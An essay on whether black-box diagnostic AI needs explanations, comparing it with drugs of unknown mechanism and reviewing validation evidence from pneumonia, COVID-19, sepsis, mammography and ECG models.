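Vane's discovery changed how doctors use aspirin. Researchers later found that aspirin permanently disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, and that platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot, cannot replace the enzyme. A platelet lives for about ten days, so a daily dose too small to do much for a headache is enough to make clots less likely. Trials then confirmed that low doses prevent further heart attacks in people who have already had one.

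Lithium shows that even a partial understanding of a drug can be useful. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a low-salt diet or certain diuretics can make the body retain it until it reaches poisonous levels. A doctor can predict that danger without knowing how lithium steadies mood.

Knowing how a drug works also helps doctors decide which patients a trial result applies to. After CAST, guidelines warned against flecainide for people with almost any structural heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went well beyond the evidence, because CAST had studied only patients who had had a heart attack. When the first results came out in 1989, nobody knew why the drugs killed people. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and to muscle still short of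 blood, and notes that few of the patients had had surgery or other procedures to restore the blood supply. If that explanation is correct, flecainide may be safe for someone whose heart has neither problem. But this is again an argument from a plausible mechanism, and researchers should test it before many patients rely on it.

It is harder to show that knowing how drugs work makes them safer overall. Araujo and colleagues warn that not knowing a drug's mechanism could cause safety problems, but they found no significant difference in how often the mechanism was known between drugs withdrawn for safety reasons and other drugs. Withdrawals are rare, so their comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

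### Do causal claims need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that the effect goes with the cause and that a mechanism links them. A correlation might be due to chance or to a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the effect, while a known mechanism may be cancelled out by another, as apparently happened with flecainide.

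Critics cite the histories above in reply. Surgeons in 1846 knew that ether caused unconsciousness, and it would be odd to say that they couldn't have known this until someone identified the relevant protein. Howick adds that a good randomised trial already deals with third factors because it assigns the drug at random.

Defenders answer that the thesis requires only good evidence that some mechanism exists, not a description of it. Surgeons had such evidence, since patients lost consciousness when they inhaled the vapour and woke when they stopped inhaling it. This answer reconciles the thesis with the counterexamples, but it makes the requirement so easy to meet that many treatments nobody can explain would satisfy it.

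The thesis does not apply directly to a diagnostic model, because an ophthalmologist who accepts a flag from the retinal model believes that a high score correlates with disease, not that the model caused it. The worry behind the thesis still applies, because the correlation may rest on a shortcut, such as a mark from one clinic's camera, and vanish elsewhere. A doctor doesn't need to know every step from retina to score to rule that out, but somebody needs evidence that the score depends on the patient's eye rather than the camera.

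### How a diagnosis differs from a drug

Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who makes this point against London's argument, saying that drug trial results are often thought to carry over to ordinary practice, but that a model can do much worse even at another hospital in the same city.

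A model's weights, like a drug's molecule, stay the same unless the developer changes them, but the photographs a model reads vary, as do the patients who take a drug. The effect of dronedarone, for example, depends heavily on who takes it. In 2011 researchers stopped a trial in people with a permanently irregular heart rhythm because those on the drug had more strokes, heart failure and deaths from cardiovascular causes. Blackman and Veerapen add that an explanation would not make a model work elsewhere, and that the remedy is better data and open reporting of how developers built and tested it. Still, doctors have more reason to retest a model than a drug, because hospitals can replace their cameras overnight and human kidneys do not change that fast.

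Chan, who objects to black boxes because doctors owe patients explanations, thinks lithium in particular is a bad comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it, and can withhold it if the trials included few people of her patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do the same with a black box by comparing her patient with the people in the training data. But she can do this only if the developer has described those people in enough detail.

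Another difference is that a drug acts on the body, whereas a diagnosis is a claim that a doctor can weigh against other evidence before acting on it. This seems to favour black boxes, because a patient cannot take back a pill once it has had its effect. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, use the same fact to argue for explanations. Doctors routinely combine conflicting results, such as a scan that suggests an infection and a blood test that shows no sign of one. If an explanation shows that the model treated blood results as normal when the doctor finds them worrying, she has a reason to doubt its conclusion.

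She may not know whether the model's flag is new evidence. Suppose one in ten patients like hers has the disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. She sees a small haemorrhage, which is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The model then flags the photograph, and its flags are also nine times as common in people with the disease. If the flag is independent of what she saw, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the model flagged the photograph only because of the same haemorrhage, the flag adds no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

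She can't tell which of these it is from the model's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers could find out, without explaining anything, by counting how often patients with both a haemorrhage and a flag turn out to be ill. But they can't do that for every combination of findings a doctor might meet. This is the best reason I know for thinking that a correct explanation adds something to a proven record of accuracy.

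Drugs also have known doses and a long record of side effects. A model's threshold is something like a dose, but a model has no comparable record. That record matters because trials miss many safety problems. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* describes a study of newly approved drugs. The FDA later took 123 safety actions on those drugs, including three withdrawals and 61 boxed warnings, its most serious kind of warning. The median delay was 4.2 years. Nicholas Downing, one of the researchers, told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that some uncertainty about safety always remains when a drug is approved.

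Hospitals could monitor models more closely than drugs, because software can record every result it gives. The difficulty is learning which results were wrong. A patient who gets a rash after taking a new pill may suspect the pill, but a patient whose cancer a model missed may never know a model was involved.

### A blood test, an X-ray machine and a colleague

Cinà and colleagues think comparing AI with drugs is misguided, and they prefer to compare it with an X-ray machine. Only trained staff may operate one, because operators need to know how it can fail. Cinà and colleagues also say that the lack of explanations for some treatments is a problem to solve and does not justify going without explanations elsewhere.

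The history of X-rays only partly fits their argument. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery at the end of 1895, and within weeks doctors were using X-rays to look at broken bones. The "X" stood for unknown, and physicists did not establish that the rays were waves until 1912. Doctors could use the rays because they could check the pictures against the bones. But they did not know that the rays cause burns and cancer, and many early operators were injured or killed. Today's operators need to know about these hazards and what spoils an image, such as a patient moving. A list of a black box's known failures would give its users some similar knowledge, even if nobody could explain its individual results.

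A blood test is more like the retinal model than a drug is, since both give a number that a doctor weighs with other evidence. Few doctors could describe the chemistry of the tests they order, but chemists can, and that helps when a test goes wrong. Many laboratory tests use biotin, a vitamin, to hold their ingredients together. People who take large doses of biotin for their hair and nails can therefore get false results, including a falsely low reading on a test for heart attacks. Once chemists understood the problem, they could work out which other tests were at risk. If something similar interfered with the retinal model, no one could work out from its weights which patients were at risk, and researchers would have to find them by testing.

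Comparing a model to a consulted colleague suggests a higher standard. A colleague can say that she would have read the scan differently had she known about last week's operation, which a model given only the image cannot do. But a colleague can also lose her licence and shares responsibility for her advice, so part of the trust doctors place in her does not depend on her explanations.

Of these, the blood test seems to me the best guide to how a doctor should use a black box, which is as one piece of evidence with known error rates but less warning than usual of when it will fail. The drug precedent shows only that the lack of a known mechanism can't be enough to rule out a diagnostic model, since medicine has never required one before using a treatment. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe, and the famous examples are a biased sample, because people remember the unexplained drugs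 that worked.

Ether, aspirin and lithium also came into use without the kind of trial that London demands. Doctors could adopt ether because they could plainly see that the patient lay still while the surgeon cut. A diagnostic model's mistakes are much harder to see. When it wrongly clears someone, nothing happens at the time, so researchers have to follow up the people it cleared to find out how many were ill.

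## What it takes to prove a diagnostic model accurate

A diagnostic model's misses are hard to see, so researchers have to look for them. They start by testing the model on held-out patients, whose records come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. They can then test it at other hospitals, which is called external validation, and run it on current patients without showing anyone the results. After that, they can randomly assign patients to care with or without the model and compare outcomes. Once doctors are using the model, hospitals can keep monitoring it. Each step can reveal faults that the earlier ones miss, and some well-known models have passed one step and failed the next.

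### How often a flag is right

A test on held-out patients gives the model's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose both are 90%, and a specialist clinic and a screening programme each use the model on 1,000 people. In the clinic 20% of them have the disease, and in the screening programme 2% do.

| | Specialist clinic (20% ill) | Screening programme (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people the model flags | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
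| Healthy people the model flags | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Chance that a flagged person is ill | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |
| Ill people among those it clears | 20 of 740 | 2 of 884 |

In general,

chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × share ill) ÷ (sensitivity × share ill + (1 − specificity) × share healthy)

More than five in six of the model's flags in the screening programme are false alarms, although a doctor who hears that it is "90% accurate" might expect nine in ten to be right. The model may still be useful, because a flag raises the chance of disease from 2% to 16%, which could justify a second test, and very few of the people the model clears are ill.

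The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. They often differ, because patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Testing a model on held-out patients can rule out that it has just memorised its training examples, but it can't establish that the model has learned to recognise the disease, because those patients share the training patients' hospital, machines and paperwork.

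Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that testing a model only on patients from the hospitals where it was trained can overstate its accuracy. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

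The cause was that radiologists' reports pointed to pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network that recognised the hospital could score well without analysing the lungs. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one sick and one healthy person in which the sick person is ranked higher, with ties counted as half. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs here, the sick person came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would get those pairs right. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, which ignores the image, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

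A network trained only to recognise the hospital was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also showed which hospital it came from.

They then built training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network's AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out patients and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The AUC rose on held-out patients because the network had learned something that was useful only at the hospitals it was trained on.

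Testing exposed this fault, and heat maps later helped explain it by highlighting the token. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. But there was a warning even without the Indiana data. When the researchers scored the original network on each hospital's held-out patients separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, down from 0.931 for the two combined.

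Building a model for a single hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and a network could tell portable X-rays from the two places apart without error. The researchers found out how only by looking through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

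### COVID-19 models and shortcuts that travel

External validation can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube instead. It might do well at every hospital, since they all use such tubes, and still miss a newly arrived patient who doesn't have one yet.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee looked for shortcuts of both kinds in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal publication 2021). Early in the pandemic, many groups announced models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave and his colleagues rebuilt a model of this type from similar data. They took 408 X-rays of people with COVID-19 from a collection that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and about 112,000 X-rays of people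 without it from the NIH. Every difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

The model did well on held-out images but lost half of its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did not generalize any better. The researchers then used heat maps, which often highlighted the edges of the image, the patient's shoulders and the technicians' left and right markers. To test the markers' effect, they swapped them between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose about a millionfold, a larger change than nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches produced.

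External validation showed the drop in performance, but inspecting the model revealed a problem that external validation had missed. Patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it, and the difference was much the same in the Spanish data as in the training data, so some of the performance that remained in Spain may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients.

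Of these three failures, that one makes the strongest case for explanations, but it doesn't show that anyone has to understand the whole model. The researchers used the heat maps to decide what to swap, but swapping the markers was a black-box test, since they changed the input and watched the output. Researchers can also search the data for shortcuts before they build a diagnostic model, though only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), a team trained networks to look only for particular shortcuts and ran them on four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. The networks could predict the diagnosis from sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals.

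### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly kill. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone outside the company had published a proper test. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) and reported an AUC of 0.63, much worse than the figures Epic had given.

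The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) lists the model's sensitivity as 33% and specificity as 83%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so among 1,000 patients about 70 would have had it. The model would have flagged 23 of them and missed 47, while raising about 158 false alarms. Doctors and nurses had not recognised how poorly the model performed because, as the review points out, they see alerts one patient at a time, and nobody can work out an error rate that way.

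Much of the disagreement with Epic was about how to determine which patients had sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. To a large extent, the model was flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), it reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

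Testing elsewhere exposed the fault in this case too, although inspecting the model would have given an early warning. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors from the patient's record. People can usually understand such a model if they have the weights, but Epic's was proprietary. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of factors might have guessed that the model was partly following her own decisions, but she could not have told from the list that it would miss two-thirds of the cases.

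One external validation is not enough either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that published AUCs for the Epic sepsis model range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Because of this distribution shift, a good result from a healthier population would have misled a hospital with sicker patients.

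### Running a model silently

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that were starting to use the new version. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old one at every site.

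The results still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the researchers had to set the model's threshold as low as 14 out of 100 at one site and as high as 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore have had far more missed cases or false alarms than it expected. At the thresholds set for each site, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Silent running can also reveal practical problems that don't show up in old records. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

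The main advantage of running a model silently is that it can't change the outcomes it has to predict. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a test for bacteria in blood or another body fluid. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Or it might prompt early treatment that prevents organ damage, and then a correct alert would look false. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so only the old model ran silently. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring, although the two distortions could have cancelled each other out.

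What silent running can't show is whether doctors will respond to the model, or whether patients will benefit if they do.

### MASAI and the shortage of trials

Comparing patients whose doctors use a model with patients whose doctors don't can mislead unless the groups are assigned at random. A study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, found fewer deaths among patients whose clinicians responded to an alert within three hours than among patients whose clinicians took longer. Clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

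The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

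The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's normal screening result and before her next screening is due, or within two years if that screening was her last. These are a good test because they include the cancers that screening missed, and identifying them doesn't require anyone to agree on how to read a mammogram.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more, and they could.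 But they could not rule out that the AI made no difference, so the trial did not establish the "12%" reduction in AusDoc's headline.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from finding harmless cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. However, the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have surfaced later, and finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. Every cancer found at screening counts as a success in the trial, so finding more harmless ones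 would also raise the measured sensitivity. Researchers would need to follow the women for longer, and eventually count deaths, to find out how much the extra detection helps.

MASAI still meets London's demand better than almost any other study of diagnostic AI. Radiologists used scores without being able to trace how the AI had produced them, and the women they screened did about as well as those in the control group, or better. The trial does not show that the AI could work alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

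Few AI devices have evidence of this kind. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. They found a clinical study for 505 devices and a randomised one for 12 (1.3%). An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 6 randomised trials among 691 devices.

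Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter standard, counting only registered trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death or a stroke. They found three. They searched for registrations through links on the FDA's own pages and will have missed trials not linked there, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, London's conditions would exclude most of the AI devices now on the American market, including any interpretable ones.

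### Language models on simulated patients

Language models, which can discuss a case in words, have recently matched or beaten doctors in several studies. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes two of these studies. One tested MIRA, an AI system that researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg helped develop, on more than 500 emergency cases from a public American database. MIRA could order tests and see the recorded results, while a second AI program played the patient. On 311 cases that doctors also attempted, MIRA got 87.8% of the diagnoses right, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists.

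The cases were real, but MIRA may not have passed even the lowest step, because its underlying models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, may have been trained on the database. If so, the patients were not held out. The developers acknowledge this possibility and add that the simulated patient may have communicated more clearly than people in an emergency department usually do.

Google's AMIE handled 100 invented cases over several visits, with actors playing the patients by text chat. Reviewers rated its plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for 21 primary care doctors. The comparison was careful, but it involved no real patients, so it gives little evidence about health outcomes. The developers say AMIE is not ready for real-world use.

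Two other results come from written cases. Microsoft reported in 2025 that MAI-DxO, in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors, solved about 85% of 304 published teaching cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved 20%. Journals choose such cases because they are difficult, and every patient in them has a condition to diagnose, so they can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. Researchers also gave OpenAI's o1 the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department, and it did better than two experienced physicians. That is closer to external validation because nobody had edited the records for teaching, but the study covered only one hospital and the model was not used in the patients' care.

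Language models also go out of date faster than researchers can test them. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model by the time the study appeared. The Decoder reports that when Google's researchers moved the system to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, AMIE's specialised design made almost no difference. The newer model may well be better, but a hospital that installs it can't assume it makes the same mistakes as the old one.

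### Knowing when the proof has expired

A critic of black boxes can accept the good results above and still ask how anyone will know when they no longer apply. MASAI tested one AI system on Swedish women in 2021 and 2022, and its result may not hold if a clinic buys new X-ray machines or its patients get older. Someone who understood what the model responds to could say which changes matter instead of guessing from its record. That record can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023), researchers retested a model on a larger and more recent set of X-rays, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The possible causes they considered included changes in vaccination, age and severity of disease.

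Defenders of black boxes reply that hospitals can find out by monitoring. There is some evidence that regulators catch faulty devices. Windecker and colleagues found that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of those 43 within about 14 months of authorisation. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that recalls were more common among devices whose public documents lacked information about clinical studies. But a recall happens only after somebody notices a problem, and some kinds of mistake are easier to notice than others.

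The screening programme described earlier tests 1,000 people a month, 2% of them ill, using a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity. The model flags about 116 people a month. If a new camera lowers its specificity to 80%, that number rises to 214, and staff will notice within weeks. If the camera instead lowers its sensitivity to 70%, the model misses 6 ill people a month rather than 2, but the number of flags only falls from 116 to 112, which is well within normal monthly variation.

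To detect the missed cases, the programme has to examine some of the people the model cleared. If specialists check 100 of these people at random each month, they will find about 8 missed cases in a year, compared with about 3 with the old camera. By then the model will have missed 48 more people than it would have with the old camera. For breast cancer the delay would be longer, because interval cancers can take two years to appear.

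A much quicker method is to use both cameras to photograph 100 people known to have the disease, then compare the model's results. The model would flag about 90 of them with the old camera and 70 with the new one, so the programme would discover the problem before it screened anyone. This doesn't require understanding the model, but someone has to suspect that the camera matters. Monitoring therefore answers the critic well for changes that a hospital knows about and thinks to test. For other changes it works slowly, and patients are harmed in the meantime. A partial explanation could shorten that time if it shows the hospital what to test, just as the heat maps led DeGrave and his colleagues to the markers on the X-rays.

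## Signals in scans and heart tracings that no human can see

Chan's co-pilot exception depends on a doctor being able to confirm a model's suggestion herself, but some models respond to patterns that specialists cannot find even when they know the right answer. In those cases, she cannot confirm the suggestion by looking at the image again and needs another check, which does not exist for some claims.

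| What the model claims | How to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is male | Medical record, at once | Nothing that matters for care |
| The heart pumps weakly | Ultrasound, within days or weeks | Whether the patients it cleared are well |
| The heart sometimes beats irregularly | A monitor worn for weeks, or the patient's later course | Whether a patient with a clear monitor has the condition |
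| The patient has a 3% risk of cancer | The later course of many such patients | Whether the figure was right for this patient |
| The patient is Black | Only the patient's own answer | Whether the signal has affected a diagnosis |

### Sex, heart rhythm and future cancer

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The network predicted patients' sex, which ophthalmologists knew of no way to tell from such photographs, with an AUC of 0.97 in both 12,026 British patients and 999 patients of American clinics. Nobody needs AI to find out a patient's sex, but because it is on record, predicting it is a clean test of whether photographs hold information that specialists have missed.

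Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. It often comes and goes, so a ten-second heart tracing may look normal. In 2019 Attia and colleagues trained a network to use tracings in normal rhythm to identify patients who had atrial fibrillation at other times. *A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of Machine Learning* reports that the network had an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* gives the usual explanation, that early disease in the heart's upper chambers causes subtle changes in the tracing even while the rhythm is normal.

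In the test set, 8.4% of patients had known atrial fibrillation, so about one flag in four was correct. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been patients with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. Noseworthy and colleagues looked for such patients by giving about 1,000 people at risk of stroke a heart monitor to wear for up to 30 days. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 people the model had classified as high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 it had classified as low-risk (1.6%). The model was therefore good at choosing whom to monitor, although the monitors found no atrial fibrillation in more than nine in ten of the people it flagged. That doesn't prove the model wrong about them, because their next episode may come later.

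A forecast of cancer takes years to check. Sybil, an AI model that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital published in 2023, uses one CT scan to estimate a person's risk of developing lung cancer over the next six years. Its AUC for predicting cancer within one year was 0.92 on held-out scans from an American screening trial, though some of those cancers were probably already visible on the scans.

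The FDA has authorised a similar product for breast cancer, as the company behind it announced on 30 May 2025. Clairity Breast gives a five-year risk from an ordinary screening mammogram, using patterns that "may not be visible to the human eye", in the words of Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025). It plays no part in the radiologist's own reading, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*, so a woman can get a high score with a mammogram that the radiologist has called normal. The company says it validated the software on more than 77,000 mammograms. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has since begun giving patients their scores. (Mirai, an older academic model for the same task, has an interpretable counterpart.)

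Suppose the software gives 1,000 women a 3% risk of developing breast cancer within five years. If it is right, about 30 of them will, and a count of 60 would show that something is wrong. No single woman's outcome could show that, since a woman with a 3% risk may or may not get cancer. As in MASAI, harmless cancers could also make the software look more accurate than it is, if women with high scores have extra scans that find them.

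### From a flag to an ultrasound

The EAGLE trial tested a model that reads a heart tracing and estimates whether the patient has a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. The trial defined "low" as 50% or less. People can have a weak heart for some time without symptoms, and doctors cannot reliably recognise it from the tracing, but they can quickly check the model's flags with an ultrasound, which measures ejection fraction directly.

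The trial enrolled adults with no known heart failure who had an ordinary heart tracing between August 2019 and March 2020. The model ran on every tracing. If it flagged one and the patient's clinician was on a team receiving results, she got an email suggesting she consider an ultrasound. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* adds that a report in the patient's record briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions. If the clinician neither ordered the ultrasound nor gave a reason for declining it, she got another email. She decided whether to order the ultrasound, and the diagnosis was based on its results, not the model's score.

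The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the model's results or not. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients when they had the results and in 1.6% when they didn't, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small. Clinicians in the two groups ordered similar numbers of ultrasounds, so the gain came from choosing better whom to scan.

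None of these clinicians had to know what the model had found in the tracing. If the model had been relying on a shortcut, the ultrasound would have shown a normal heart and the patient would have lost about an hour. But that safeguard covers only the patients a model flags. No email went out about the patients this model cleared, and a clinician who saw a negative report in the record might have been less likely to order a scan.

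Two later trials found much the same. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested alerts on hospital wards in Taiwan. The alerts led doctors to consult cardiologists more often, and the ultrasounds they ordered found more disease. The other trial enrolled pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled all three trials, with 37,467 participants, and found 36% more new diagnoses with AI (confidence interval 12% to 64%).

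A diagnosis helps a patient only if treatment follows and works. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese ward trial was designed to show that patients were better off.

In 2024 Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues, from the same Taiwanese group, reported a randomised trial that did measure deaths. Among 15,965 hospital patients, a model used heart tracings to estimate each patient's risk of dying soon. In one group, doctors received an alert about patients at high risk. Within 90 days 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the result only just excludes no effect, and another team should repeat the trial. It is still the most striking result for London's side in this field. No single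 test confirms that a patient is at high risk of death, so the doctors could not verify the alert as EAGLE's clinicians could. They could only examine the patient, order tests and watch more closely, which seems to have been enough to reduce deaths.

### Race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. It ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and was 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

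The researchers then looked for the signal by testing whether other facts about the patients could predict race without the image, and by damaging the images in various ways. The results below are mostly for Black patients. The figures for single patches of the X-ray are for White patients against everyone else, and come from an earlier version of the paper, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), *Reading Race*.

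| What the network had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| The whole chest X-ray | 0.98 |
| Body mass index, no image | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases, no image | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together, no image | 0.65 at most |
| Only X-rays with no disease finding | 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed, to hide bone density | 0.96 |
| Training data with diseases equally distributed | 0.75 |
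| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays with the areas highlighted by heat maps covered up | 0.67 or more |
| X-rays with one ninth blanked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| One ninth of the X-ray alone | 0.60 to 0.88 |

Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. The networks still predicted race well when the images were filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Keeping to one hospital and one make of equipment didn't remove the signal either. The only things that weakened it much were equalising the diseases and degrading the images so severely that a radiologist might not be able to use them.

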